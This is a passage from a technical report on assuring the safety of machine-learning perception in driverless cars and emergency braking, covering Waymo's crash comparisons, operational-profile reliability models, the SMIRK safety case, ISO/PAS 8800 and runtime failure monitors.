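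The calculation needs the right frequency for the event and staged tests that resemble it. It also assumes that the list of dangerous situations is complete. Waymo, which operates driverless taxis in several US cities, simulated its software in reconstructions of fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona. The software avoided all of the crashes when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. If the simulator is accurate, this is good evidence about how the software handles situations in which human drivers cause fatal crashes. But a list of human crashes leaves out faults that only software has. The Tempe car's software, for example, discarded the pedestrian's previous positions each time it reclassified her, which a human driver would not do.

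### Weighting local error rates

A reliability model from Dong, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, combines test results with the frequency of each kind of input. It divides all possible inputs into small regions and calculates the probability λ that the network misclassifies the next one:

λ = Op₁λ₁ + Op₂λ₂ + … + Opₘλₘ

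Here Opᵢ is the probability that the next input falls in region i, and λᵢ is the error rate within that region. The probabilities make up the operational profile. This invented example uses three large regions and two cars with the same pedestrian detector.

| Region | Error rate | Share of inputs, commuter's car | Contribution | Share of inputs, night taxi | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
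| Daylight | 0.1% | 90% | 0.09% | 30% | 0.03% |
| Dusk | 1% | 8% | 0.08% | 20% | 0.20% |
| Night | 5% | 2% | 0.10% | 50% | 2.50% |
| Total | | 100% | 0.27% | 100% | 2.73% |

The taxi's detector makes ten times as many errors, although the network is identical.

Dong and colleagues demonstrate the method on a network that sorts points in a square into two classes. They divide the square into 62,500 cells, each small enough that all its points should belong to the same class. They use collected data to estimate how often new points will fall in each cell, and they test random points in the cell to find its error rate. They then weight each cell's error rate by that estimated frequency and add up the results, which gives an estimated error rate of 0.49% for the network.

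The same network got 1.8% of a separate set of test points wrong, almost four times as many. For a second artificial dataset, the estimate was 0.83% and the measured error was 8%. Part of the gap probably arises because the method takes the network's own most frequent answer as correct in cells without collected data, so a network that is wrong throughout such a cell appears to make no errors. The stated upper limit of 0.49% for the first dataset also looks too low. The paper's own formula gives 0.88% from the published mean and variance, unless the column labelled variance actually contains standard deviations.

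The space of possible camera images has too many regions to test them all. Dong and colleagues compress the images into a few features, estimate how common each combination is, and test only a sample of regions. They assume that the collected data have the same mix as real operation, which they admit may be false because developers often balance their training data. They also treat successive inputs as independent, which does not hold for video frames. Their method gives an error probability per image, so an engineer designing a braking system still has to work out which errors would lead to a crash.

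Even so, the model shows explicitly how exposure affects the result, and engineers can recalculate that result for another city or season. Some of its developers had previously worked on the Bayesian calculation without specifying where the prior evidence should come from, and they propose this model as a source.

### Fleets that have driven the miles

When Kalra and Paddock wrote their report, Google's test fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles in automated mode. Waymo, which grew out of that project, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. A fleet can therefore accumulate this many miles, but mostly after release, so the decision that the cars are safe enough to release has to be based on other evidence.

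Waymo states that even this distance is too short for a statistically significant comparison of deaths, and it does not report deaths separately. At the national rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, a fleet that caused 80% fewer deaths would need to drive about 578 million miles to have an 87% chance of demonstrating any improvement. Waymo has also changed its software repeatedly and pools the miles of all versions.

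Several comparisons with human drivers now exist for less severe outcomes. Waymo publishes its own, based on the crash reports that NHTSA requires. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organisation funded by car insurers, describes its independent analysis in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). The analysis used the same federal reports but had to rely on Waymo for the mileage. Collision Repair Mag gives the crash rates from that study. The reinsurer Swiss Re worked with Waymo to compare insurance claims, and *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises their results. The intervals in the table are calculated from the numbers of driverless crashes and treat the human rates as exact, so the full uncertainty is larger.

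| Comparison | Driverless miles | Outcome | Driverless rate per million miles | Human rate per million miles | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 271.3 million | Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Waymo | 271.3 million | Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% | 79–85% |
| IIHS | 50 million | Crash that people would normally report to police | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% | 60–76% |
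| Swiss Re and Waymo | 25.3 million | Bodily-injury claim | Not given | Not given | 92% | Not given |

The driverless cars did much better in all four results. The first row is based on about three crashes, where human drivers would have had 58.

The size of the reduction depends on the human benchmark. Waymo uses human crashes on surface streets in the same areas and gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. It also adjusts the human injury-crash rate upward because an estimated 32% of injury crashes are not reported to the police. Without that correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. Waymo does not adjust for the time of day, although crash rates are generally higher late at night.

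Streetsblog (2026) argues that the average human driver is far too low a benchmark, since the average includes drunk and distracted drivers as well as old cars. The insurance study partly addresses this by also using the newest human-driven vehicles as a benchmark. Bodily-injury claims were still 90% lower than for those vehicles. Waymo considers a comparison with sober, attentive drivers difficult because nobody records how many miles they drive.

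IIHS had to decide which of the minor incidents in the federal data a reasonable person would have reported to the police. It judged that only 22% of 736 crashes qualified, 64 of which involved driverless Waymo cars. If it had counted twice as many of the Waymo crashes, the reduction in crashes would have been 37%. But many people don't report crashes that they should, which lowers the human crash rate and makes Waymo look worse in comparison. The results also vary widely by city, with 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix, 35% fewer in San Francisco and 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small. Streetsblog suggests that the San Francisco result may reflect inconsistent police reporting.

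Some of the injury reduction comes from empty cars. According to Jang, 52% of driverless crashes involved a car with no passengers. Among the more serious crashes, somebody was injured in 28% of those with driverless cars and 66% of those with human drivers. When Jang counted only driverless cars with passengers, the injury rate rose from 28% to 44%, so empty cars accounted for about 42% of the gap between driverless and human-driven cars. An empty car does spare people from injury, but that isn't evidence that it drives well. Waymo points out that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and that crashes with an airbag deployment in any vehicle were also 82% less frequent, so empty seats cannot explain most of the reduction in crashes.

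Jang's comparison doesn't require mileage data, so it can include companies that don't publish any, but it cannot show whether any company's cars crash less often than human drivers. In the more serious rear-end crashes, driverless cars struck another vehicle about once for every eight times another vehicle struck them. Human drivers struck and were struck equally often. This difference could mean that driverless cars rarely fail to stop, but needless braking would also shift the ratio by causing other vehicles to hit them.

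These results apply to Waymo's cars on the roads where they drove. Quartz (2026) reports the objection that the cars drive only on urban roads the company has mapped in advance. Waymo's published comparison leaves out freeways, and the cities it covers have little snow. IIHS could not calculate rates for other operators because they do not publish their driverless mileage.

### What an average crash rate leaves out

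A low average crash rate can conceal a serious malfunction. Suppose a fault in Waymo's software caused one additional serious crash every 100 million miles. The reduction in serious crashes would fall from 95% to about 90%, which would still look excellent. Engineers would have to investigate individual crashes to notice the shared cause.

In April 2026, a Waymo car drove onto a flooded road in San Antonio at about 40 mph, according to the Dallas Observer's *Waymo suspends robotaxi operation in Dallas following scrutiny over software, safety* (2026). Waymo recalled up to 3,791 vehicles, and later suspended service in six cities after two more cars stopped in floodwater in Atlanta. So few miles are driven in floods that the average crash rate barely reflects how the cars behave in them. But during a storm, many cars running the same software may make the same mistake within hours.

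Some malfunctions cause no crash. The Dallas Observer also describes a Waymo car that blocked an ambulance near a mass shooting in Austin, and two reports of automated vehicles in that city failing to stop for school buses. Crash rates exclude such malfunctions, even though delaying an ambulance can lead to a death.

It is also hard to tell from the average who is at risk. Waymo reports seven crashes that injured pedestrians, compared with an expected 93 for human drivers. If one pedestrian in ten is a child and children face the same risk as adults, two or more of the seven crashes would involve a child about 15% of the time by chance alone. Two injured children would therefore be only weak evidence that children face a higher risk, and a record with no injured children could not rule it out.

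The fleet figures are also of limited use to an engineer who works on emergency braking, because they describe the whole vehicle. A Waymo car may avoid a pedestrian because of its lidar, its map or its low speed, even if its camera network missed the person. A supplier of camera-based braking systems for ordinary cars therefore can't use Waymo's record as evidence for its own detector.

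## Expert judgement, standards and the safety case

Image tests, simulations and trials produce numbers, but people have to decide how many errors are acceptable and explain why the results together justify a release. Many manufacturers do this in a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

### Asking the people who will use the system

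Expert opinion relies on people from outside the development team who know the field where the system will work but need not know anything about AI. Myllyaho and colleagues found this method in three of the 90 papers they reviewed.

One of the three papers describes a program that helps fire services allocate resources in an emergency. Its developers showed fire officers example scenarios and asked which features would help and which shortcomings or delays they could tolerate. The officers were willing to accept lower accuracy, and their answers suggested thresholds for further development.

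That answer does not apply to emergency braking. A fire officer can ignore bad advice, but a driver has no time to overrule a car that brakes by itself. Testers can still use the question if they ask about a specific error. Suppose drivers say they would tolerate one needless stop a year, and they drive 400 hours a year. Testers then need about 1,200 hours of driving without a needless stop to show with 95% confidence that the system meets this limit.

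Drivers can only say what is acceptable to them, though. Pedestrians bear most of the harm from missed detections, so a limit on misses should not depend on what drivers find convenient.

Myllyaho and colleagues warn that a short session can also miss serious problems. If experts discuss 12 randomly chosen scenarios and the system fails in 1% of all scenarios, they have only an 11% chance of seeing a failure. Developers can choose difficult scenarios instead, but then the experts see only difficulties the developers already know about. Some teams compare their system with an established program, which may have its own weaknesses. The reviewers therefore suggest combining expert opinion with other methods, as one of the three papers did. Expert opinion is most useful early on, when it can still change what the developers build.

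### Estimating what reviewers overlooked

Experts can review documents as well as finished systems. Borg and colleagues held two formal inspections for SMIRK, one of its requirements and one of its data specification. Each reviewer first read the document alone, and the group compared findings two weeks later. The reviewers worked for the project's partner organisations, so they were less independent than the fire officers.

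The team then used capture-recapture, a method from wildlife counting, to estimate how many problems remained undiscovered. Suppose one reviewer finds 20 problems, another finds 15, and 10 appear on both lists. The second reviewer found half of the first reviewer's problems, so her 15 are probably about half of all problems, which puts the total at about 30. Together they found 25, which leaves about five. The estimate is too low if both reviewers tend to overlook the same things, as engineers with similar training might.

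The inspection of the requirements led to two additions. SMIRK has to recognise pedestrians whatever their size and whatever their appearance.

### A small safety case for emergency braking

A safety case starts with a top claim, such as "This braking system is acceptably safe on urban roads at up to 70 km/h, by day and under street lighting." The manufacturer has to define "acceptably safe", perhaps as missing at most 1% of the people the car should brake for and making at most one needless stop in 400 hours. Sub-claims then divide the top claim into parts that evidence can support.

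| Part | Sub-claim | Evidence | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | The images represent the people, roads and light the car will encounter | Counts for each group and condition, checks of the labels | Few half-hidden children at night |
| Model | The detector finds people in every group early enough | Miss rates by group on new recordings, lengths of runs of missed frames | The test images may have the same gaps as the training images |
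| Integration | The car brakes in time with its real camera, chip and brakes | Hardware-in-the-loop timing tests, 300 track tests without a miss | Every track test used a dummy |
| Operation | The system recognises unsuitable conditions, and the manufacturer notices new problems | Tests of the check for unfamiliar images, a plan for collecting field data | A plan is not yet a result |

Each step also needs a reason why the evidence supports the claim. The 300 track tests support a miss rate below 1% only if the detector responds to a dummy as it does to a person. If nobody has checked this, the argument has a gap even though every test succeeded.

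The top claim can be no more certain than the weakest sub-claim. Suppose assessors are 95% confident in each of the first three sub-claims and 60% confident in the one about operation. If the doubts are independent, the probability that all four hold is 0.95³ × 0.6, or about 51%. Certainty about the data would raise this to only 54%, but raising confidence in operation to 90% would raise it to 77%. If the doubts are related, the probability is between 45% and 60%. These percentages are themselves expert judgements, so they are better for deciding where to do more work than whether to release the car.

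Before release, operation will often be the weakest part, because the evidence about it is mostly a prediction.

### The published case for SMIRK

Borg and colleagues published a complete safety case for SMIRK's pedestrian recognition component. They followed AMLAS, a six-stage method from the University of York that covers scope, requirements, data, training, verification and deployment. Each stage ends with its own argument, drawn as a diagram of claims and evidence. The process involves 34 documents and other items, including the datasets and the trained network.

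The table shows the main requirements and the results on the final test images.

| Requirement | Limit | Network alone | With check for unfamiliar images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians detected within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Pedestrians missed within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per image within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Position error within 80 m | At most 50 cm | At most 12.8 cm | Not given |

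In the simulated drives, the network took at most 51.6 milliseconds to process an image, about half of the 100 allowed. The team ran 25 scenarios with pedestrians and 13 with objects such as cones and cubes, then repeated all 38 with random changes of up to 10% in the numerical settings. The car did not brake for an object in any of these runs.

Borg and colleagues' own figures give a reason to doubt their conclusion that SMIRK meets all its requirements. The check for unfamiliar images reduced false detections within 50 metres from 178 to 21, but it increased missed pedestrians from 165 to 2,927. The final test images contain only three human figures, and the additional misses fall almost entirely on one of them:

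| Figure | Missed by the network alone | Missed with the check |
|---|---|---|
| Woman in business clothes | 74 (0.1%) | 87 (0.1%) |
| Child | 4,126 (6.1%) | 4,329 (6.4%) |
| Male construction worker | 54 (0.1%) | 2,600 (3.8%) |

Most misses of the child occurred more than 80 metres away, beyond the range of the requirements, while the misses of the worker occurred close to the car. Of the 2,927 misses within 50 metres, 249 involved the child and at most 87 the woman, which leaves at least 2,591 for the worker. The team filmed every figure in the same scenarios, so about 29,000 images should show the worker within 50 metres, and the component therefore missed him in about 9% of them. It meets the 7% limit on average but would fail it for the worker alone, even though the inspectors had added a requirement to recognise people whatever their appearance.

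His work clothes are the likely cause. The team trained the check on three figures in casual or business clothes, so it may have classed his outfit as unfamiliar. SMIRK also keeps rejecting any object it has rejected once, so a single wrong rejection can make it ignore a person for the rest of the encounter.

The simulated drives are evidence in SMIRK's favour. The worker appeared in four of the 25 scenarios, and the car braked for him in all four and in the four repeats with random changes. But if the car failed to brake in 9% of encounters with him, there would still be a 47% chance of it braking in all eight runs.

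The argument about the data has a similar weakness. The team chose its eight human figures to resemble the pedestrians killed on Swedish roads, but with a higher share of women for fairness. Four figures are men, three are women and one is a child. This balance applies only to the whole collection, because the team trained the network on just two men, one woman and no children.

The team also removed most of the information about each partner's contributions and responsibilities from the published case, because the industry partners feared liability. That may be acceptable for a simulator, but an assessor of a real car would need to know who approved each part.

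### Designing for imperfect perception

The National Academies concluded in 2025 that perception systems built with machine learning will never be perfect, and that the design of the whole machine has to allow for their errors. They cite a neural network meant to distinguish bears from dogs that treated snow in the background as evidence of a bear. They consider testing the main way to verify such components, so a safety case for a neural network that processes camera images consists largely of test results, with few proofs.

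Their report identifies a difficulty for claims about operation. A system should not operate outside its operational design domain, but it may need another ML component to recognise that it has left that domain. Satellite positioning can establish that a car is on a motorway, but detecting fog may depend on a neural network that processes camera images, which also makes mistakes.

Checks for unfamiliar objects have a similar limit. A network learns only the features it needs for its training task, so it may fail to distinguish a new kind of object from a familiar one. SMIRK's check could not reliably tell cylinders from people at close range, so its developers switched it off for anything less than 10 metres away. In the case of the construction worker, the check makes the opposite error and rejects a person as unfamiliar.

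The National Academies recommend that a machine respond cautiously when it is uncertain. If a car cannot identify an object 100 metres ahead, it should slow down as it approaches, which gives the camera more time and a better view. SMIRK can't do this because it brakes either with full force or not at all. A safety case for a more cautious car would have to show that the car slows down often enough to protect people but not so often that it endangers the traffic behind.

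They also expect machines in open environments to encounter new kinds of objects, such as a new type of vehicle, even within their intended domain. Developers then have to collect new images, retrain the network, adapt the controls and update the safety case.

### What the AI standards require

The main document for cars is ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), usually called ISO/PAS 8800. It extends ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to AI components and also covers some systems outside the scope of ISO 21448, such as an engine controller that uses AI to improve its performance. Manufacturers have to define safety requirements for the AI system, manage its data, test it, plan measures for operation and periodically re-evaluate the safety argument. Hazard analysis remains part of engineering the whole vehicle.

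ISO does not specify in detail what makes the remaining risk acceptably low. According to the document's introduction, uses of AI vary too widely and the technology changes too quickly to do so. Each project therefore has to make its own argument that the risk is low enough. For example, the document sets no permitted miss rate for children, so a manufacturer of pedestrian-braking systems has to justify the rate it chooses.

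ISO can publish a PAS, or publicly available specification, before a full international standard is ready. It published this one in December 2024 and now lists it as due for revision. On 7 October 2026, ISO registered projects for a successor series, starting with *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1*, on definitions and concepts, and *Part 2*, on general requirements. Both are at an early stage, so manufacturers will have to work with the 2024 document for now.

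ISO began work on two supporting reports in June 2026. One will apply the 2024 document to automotive examples. The other, *Methods and metrics for evaluating road vehicle AI safety*, could make manufacturers' evidence easier to compare, though common metrics alone would not determine how good a result has to be.

ISO/IEC TR 5469, published in 2024, gives guidance on AI in safety functions for all industries. It classifies a system by what the AI does and by how well existing safety standards suit the technology. In the simplest class, existing standards are sufficient. As a technical report, it sets no binding requirements.

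UL 4600, a US standard for autonomous products, is built around the safety case. The National Academies call it a good example because it requires evidence and reasoning for every claim, including claims about design decisions, risks and tests. A third edition in 2023 added autonomous trucks. Because the standard is aimed at autonomous operation, it fits a driverless taxi better than a braking system that assists a driver. For aircraft, the standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE have worked on a joint process standard for machine learning, ARP6983/ED-324.

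### Approval before sale in the EU

Following these standards does not by itself permit a manufacturer to sell a product. In the EU, a member state's authority must approve each type of car before it goes on sale. Since July 2024, new types have needed automatic emergency braking for pedestrians and cyclists. The EU's AI Act largely leaves the requirements for vehicles to these approval rules.

Manufacturers of most machinery may assess their own products. From 20 January 2027, the EU's Machinery Regulation will require an independent body to assess safety components that ensure a safety function through machine learning with "self-evolving behaviour". It is not obvious from the wording whether this includes a network that stays fixed after training. A company that sells a camera using such a network to stop a robot arm therefore has to clarify this before it plans how to get the camera approved.

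### Do safety cases reveal gaps or hide them?

Supporters value safety cases because they force a team to write down its assumptions and connect each claim to evidence. Assessors can then see which claims lack support. For example, SMIRK's failures to detect the construction worker are visible only because its developers published detailed results for each group.

Critics reply that a team asked to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is. This confirmation bias contributed to the deaths of all 14 people on board a British Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review, published in 2009, found that the aircraft's safety case had failed to identify the danger, partly because the people involved assumed that the Nimrod was safe anyway.

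SMIRK shows how doubtful results can count in a system's favour without any intent to deceive. Its developers judged clustered misses against a looser limit than the one in the written requirement. They examined children as the most difficult group and did not discuss the worker. The independent testers also concluded that the component met every requirement, so independent testing alone did not solve the problem.

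The lack of an agreed threshold for evidence makes such decisions hard to challenge. Borg and colleagues cite Willers and others, who consider it an open question how to determine whether a safety case covers a particular concern sufficiently. ISO's decision not to set detailed requirements leaves that question to each project. Two manufacturers could therefore present similar evidence and reach opposite conclusions without either violating the standard.

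Teams can reduce the bias by setting limits before they test and by asking a separate group to argue that the system is unsafe. The limits have to apply to each group of people as well as to the average. If SMIRK's requirements had set the 7% limit for each figure separately, SMIRK would have failed the test for the construction worker.

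## Monitors that detect failure during operation

A safety case written before release relies partly on predictions about how the machine will behave in use. A failure monitor watches the component while it runs and reports suspected malfunctions, but leaves the response to a person or another component. Many researchers use "monitor" more loosely to include devices that also discard the suspicious output.

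A monitor in a car on the road can't compare the network's output for each image with a known correct one, as a tester usually can, so it has to rely on indirect signs of failure. It can check the camera image, the values inside the network, the network's confidence score, whether successive outputs or different sensors agree, and whether the result is physically plausible.

### Comparing an image with normal driving

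One way to recognise unfamiliar images is to train a second network, an autoencoder, to compress images from normal driving into a short code and then rebuild them. The code is too short to hold every detail, so the autoencoder learns the patterns that normal images share and is poor at rebuilding images that lack them. *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Stocco, Weiss and colleagues, 2019) presents SelfOracle, a tool that measures this reconstruction error as the average squared difference between the original and rebuilt image over all pixels.

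A three-pixel image might have brightness values of 101, 101 and 99. If the autoencoder returns 100, 102 and 98, each value is off by 1, so the reconstruction error (the mean of the squared differences) is 1. In heavy rain, the values might be 160, 90 and 200, and the autoencoder might return 120, 110 and 150. The error is then (40² + 20² + 50²)/3 = 1,500.

SelfOracle sets its alarm threshold by fitting a gamma distribution to the errors from normal driving and finding the value that only a chosen share of normal images would exceed. Even if that share is one in 1,000, the monitor would raise 36 false alarms an hour with a camera running at 10 frames per second.

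Averaging the reconstruction error over the whole image makes small objects hard to detect. A pedestrian 20 pixels wide and 50 high covers 0.3% of an image of SMIRK's size. If the autoencoder gets each of those pixels wrong by 60 brightness levels, the reconstruction error rises by only 10. A lighting change that makes every pixel wrong by 10 levels raises it by 100.

*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) describes a simpler monitor that measures an image's brightness, colour saturation, entropy (roughly, how varied the pixel values are) and number of edges. The monitor raises an alarm if any of the four is more extreme than in nearly all training images.

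### Values inside the network and disagreement between networks

A box monitor checks the values in one of the network's last layers. Before release, developers collect these values for correct detections in the training images, sort them into groups and record each neuron's range within each group. The ranges for a group form a box. For example, if correct detections of pedestrians gave values from 2 to 5 in one neuron and from 1 to 4 in another, a new detection with the values 3 and 2 would lie inside the box. A detection with the values 7 and 2 would lie outside it, and the monitor would raise an alarm.

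A few extreme values can make a box much larger, so developers should build it without the training images that the network gets wrong. When Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) did this in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, their box monitor caught 77% of errors on average, up from 75%, and the share of alarms that were justified barely changed.

A box monitor that examines only reported detections has a serious gap for emergency braking, because if the network misses a person altogether, there is no detection to examine. Researchers have built separate monitors for missed objects, and Dario and colleagues list one for traffic signs.

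The network's own confidence score is the signal that takes the least computation to check, because the monitor only compares it with a threshold. But a network can give a wrong output a high score, and Stocco and colleagues consider such scores unreliable for complex driving networks. Five of the ten practitioners whom Heyn and colleagues interviewed had trouble defining metrics for a monitor, and the link between confidence and correct behaviour was especially unclear.

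An ensemble replaces the single score with scores from several networks. Developers might train five networks from different random starting values and run all of them on each image. If their scores for a possible pedestrian are 0.90, 0.88, 0.91, 0.90 and 0.87, the standard deviation is about 0.01 and the monitor raises no alarm. If the scores are 0.9, 0.2, 0.7, 0.1 and 0.6, the standard deviation is 0.30, which indicates that the training data did not determine the answer. Like differential testing, the method misses mistakes that all the networks share.

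### Agreement over time, between sensors and with physics

A person cannot vanish for a tenth of a second, so a monitor can raise an alarm when a detection disappears although nothing blocks the object from view. It can also count how often an object's label changes. Such a monitor could have detected the Tempe software's repeated label changes without being given the correct label.

A monitor can also compare sensors. If the radar reports an object 25 metres ahead for half a second and the camera network reports nothing, the monitor raises an alarm because at least one of them may be wrong. The alarm does not show which one, and a radar reflection from a metal plate in the road can cause the same disagreement as a pedestrian missed by the camera network.

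Plausibility checks use simple geometry. An object's real height equals its height in the image times its distance, divided by the camera's focal length, with image height and focal length both in pixels. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a "pedestrian" who is 200 pixels high at 20 metres would be 4 metres tall. The check takes little computation and is easy to verify, but many wrong detections have a plausible size and pass it.

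### Unfamiliar, wrong or dangerous

A monitor may look for an unfamiliar input, a wrong output or a dangerous situation. Each can occur without the other two:

| Example | Unfamiliar input | Wrong output | Dangerous situation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The network detects someone in a carnival costume on a distant pavement | Yes | No | No |
| The network misses an adult in ordinary clothes on the same pavement | No | Yes | No |
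| The network detects an adult in ordinary clothes who steps out 5 metres ahead of a car at 50 km/h | No | No | Yes |

SMIRK missed the construction worker more often because its check treated "unfamiliar" as "wrong".

The literature uses confusing terms. *Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving* (2018) calls a scene "hazardous" if the error in the driving network's speed or steering output is too large. That definition counts a large but harmless steering error on an empty road as hazardous and a correctly handled near miss as safe. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) defines a good monitor as one that rejects wrong answers and accepts correct ones, whether or not the input is familiar.

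A wrong output may not matter, for example when software that predicts the paths of other road users is wrong about a car that is driving away. The detector in *Task-Relevant Failure Detection for Trajectory Predictors in Autonomous Vehicles* (2022) aims to ignore such errors. It missed some relevant errors when the prediction was very uncertain, and it raised false alarms in normal traffic when other road users were very close and the prediction allowed for little variation.

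### What a perfect detector of unfamiliar images would miss

Guérin and colleagues tested how well detecting unfamiliar images works as a substitute for detecting errors. They paired each of three sets of familiar images with nine unfamiliar sets and used two networks for each pair, which gave 54 scenarios. Some unfamiliar images showed new kinds of objects, some were brighter, blurred or pixelated, and others contained changes calculated to fool the network. The researchers then simulated a perfect detector, which rejects every unfamiliar image and accepts every familiar one.

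When the unfamiliar images showed new kinds of objects, this perfect detector still missed more than 7% of the network's errors in at least half of the scenarios, because those errors were on familiar images. With the other two types of unfamiliar image, it generally missed a larger share and also rejected many correct answers. In one example, brightening the images reduced a network's accuracy from 94% to 80%, so a monitor that rejected every brightened image would have discarded four correct answers for each wrong one.

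A detector of unfamiliar images could miss a far larger share of errors on the road than in tests, because unfamiliar images may be rarer there. Suppose a network errs on 6% of familiar images and on every unfamiliar one. In a test with 1,000 of each, a perfect detector of unfamiliar images catches 1,000 of the 1,060 errors, or 94%. If only 10 unfamiliar images occur for every 1,000 familiar ones, it catches 10 of 70 errors, or 14%.

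Which monitor performs best depends on what it is meant to detect. Guérin and colleagues compared six monitors and found that their results for recognising unfamiliar images did not reliably predict which one caught the most errors. A supplier's score for detecting unfamiliar images is therefore weak evidence that its monitor will detect when the system misses a pedestrian.

### How many failures monitors catch

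Stocco and colleagues evaluated SelfOracle in 72 simulations of cars steered by neural networks. They added night, rain and snow, which were not in the networks' training data, and counted collisions and departures from the road as failures. SelfOracle predicted 77% of the failures, up to six seconds in advance, with a false-alarm rate of 1% in normal driving.

Predicting a crash seconds ahead is more useful than flagging a single wrong output. However, the researchers provoked the failures with unfamiliar weather, which an autoencoder can recognise. The result is weaker evidence that the monitor would predict failures in familiar conditions, such as when a network misses a pedestrian on an ordinary sunny day.

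Dario and colleagues tested monitors on a small detector that locates the runway in images from a landing aircraft. The test set had 2,212 synthetic images of 79 runways that the detector had not trained on. The detector got 20.2% of the images wrong under a strict rule that also counted poorly placed rectangles as errors. One monitor checked whether the aircraft's position and angles were within the operational design domain, another checked the four image properties, and the third was a box monitor. The percentages below follow from the published results.

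| Monitor | Errors caught | Correct images rejected | Error rate among accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 20.2% |
| Operational design domain | 23% | 20% | 19.6% |
| Image properties | 20% | 19% | 19.9% |
| Box monitor | 20% | 8% | 18.1% |
| Domain and box monitors | 37% | 25% | 17.6% |
| All three | 48% | 39% | 17.7% |

Together, the three monitors discarded 41% of the images, but the error rate among the rest fell only from 20.2% to 17.7%. The first two monitors did hardly better than random selection, since they rejected correct images almost as often as wrong ones. The box monitor was the most selective. The three together caught nearly as many errors as the sum of their separate catches, from which Dario and colleagues conclude that they complement each other. However, discarding images at random would also catch more errors as more images were discarded.

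The domain monitor may still be worth having because it enforces the limits within which the rest of the evidence applies, but it can't be relied on to find the detector's errors inside those limits.

In a second experiment, the researchers degraded the images. With strong brightening, the image-property monitor caught every error, but only because it rejected every image. With slight random noise, it rejected 99.8% of the images, although the detector was correct on 68% of them. With a moderate blur like that of frosted glass, it caught only 16% of the errors. The box monitor caught only 6% of the errors under the strongest noise, probably because the noise also disturbed the internal values the monitor relies on. Dario and colleagues consider the number of wrongly rejected images too high for safety-critical systems.

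### One real alarm in 1,050

The runway detector was wrong about one image in five. Hazards on the road are far rarer, so most of a monitor's alarms can be false even when its error rates are low. If one frame in 100,000 is hazardous, ten million frames contain 100 hazardous ones. A monitor that catches 95% of hazardous frames and raises a false alarm on 1% of the others would catch 95 of them and raise about 100,000 false alarms, so roughly one alarm in 1,050 would be real.

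In general, if h is the share of hazardous frames, s the share of these that the monitor catches and f the false-alarm rate, the probability that an alarm is real is

hs / (hs + (1 − h)f)

Raising s from 95% to 100% barely helps, because one alarm in 1,001 would then be real. Lowering f helps much more:

| False-alarm rate | False alarms per hour at 10 frames per second | Real alarms |
|---|---|---|
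| 1% | 360 | 1 in 1,050 |
| 0.1% | 36 | 1 in 106 |
| 0.001% | 0.36 | About 1 in 2 |

The same effect makes monitors look better in tests than in operation. In the runway test, 38% of the box monitor's alarms were justified. If the detector erred on one image in 10,000 and the monitor's detection and false-alarm rates stayed the same, about one alarm in 4,200 would be justified.

False alarms also tend to cluster. At a rate of 1%, an hour of driving contains 36 seconds of false alarms, which might all occur in one unusual tunnel. The driver would then notice one long false warning instead of 360 short ones. The formula is based on individual frames, so a developer also has to count separate episodes before judging how annoying or useful the monitor is.

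Another remedy is to use the monitor only when a mistake could matter. Suppose the radar detects something in the car's path in 1% of frames, and these include all the hazardous ones. One in 1,000 of those frames is then hazardous, so about one alarm in 12 is real and false alarms fall to 3.6 an hour. However, the monitor will miss any hazard that the radar doesn't detect.

### Time and memory on the car's chip

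A monitor has to share a small computer with the component it checks. An engineer interviewed by Heyn and colleagues said that a car's monitor must use very little memory and computing power, and may need its own device. SMIRK's network takes up to 51.6 milliseconds per image, so an ensemble of five run one after another would take up to 258 milliseconds, when the limit is 100. A box monitor adds only a few comparisons per detection.

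Vision-language models, large networks trained on images and text, could recognise problems that depend on the meaning of a scene. For example, an engineer could use one to check whether a detected "pedestrian" is a picture on the back of a bus. But a model with 7 billion parameters needs 14 gigabytes for its weights at 16 bits each, or 3.5 gigabytes at 4 bits, compared with 14 megabytes for SMIRK's entire network.

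Speed is a greater obstacle. The spacecraft network, with 840 million parameters, needed 134 milliseconds at 32 watts. If the time grows in proportion to the number of parameters, the 7-billion-parameter model would need about 1.1 seconds, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 15 metres. A written answer would usually take longer because it requires several passes through the model. Compression and faster chips would reduce the delay, but a model this slow is better suited to detecting roadworks or smoke well ahead than to checking each braking decision.

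The 2025 review *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* suggests that large language models could help engineers find the cause of an alarm and recommend a repair. These tasks are less urgent and can be done after the drive, away from the car.

### Monitoring in practice

The 2025 review covers 136 studies, 100 from formal research publications and 36 from other sources, such as company websites and tool documentation. Only 18 (13%) included an evaluation in industry or with practitioners. About 53% used laboratory experiments, simulations or similar academic tests, and 24% proposed a solution without evaluating it. The review excludes papers that only describe the technical details of a method for detecting unfamiliar inputs, so these percentages don't represent research on such methods.

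The review distinguishes three kinds of monitoring. In manual monitoring, engineers inspect the system from time to time or wait for users to complain. Semi-automated monitoring combines automatic steps with human judgement, and fully automated monitoring detects problems and raises alarms by itself. Even with automated tools, engineers often have to set the thresholds by hand, trading missed failures against false alarms.

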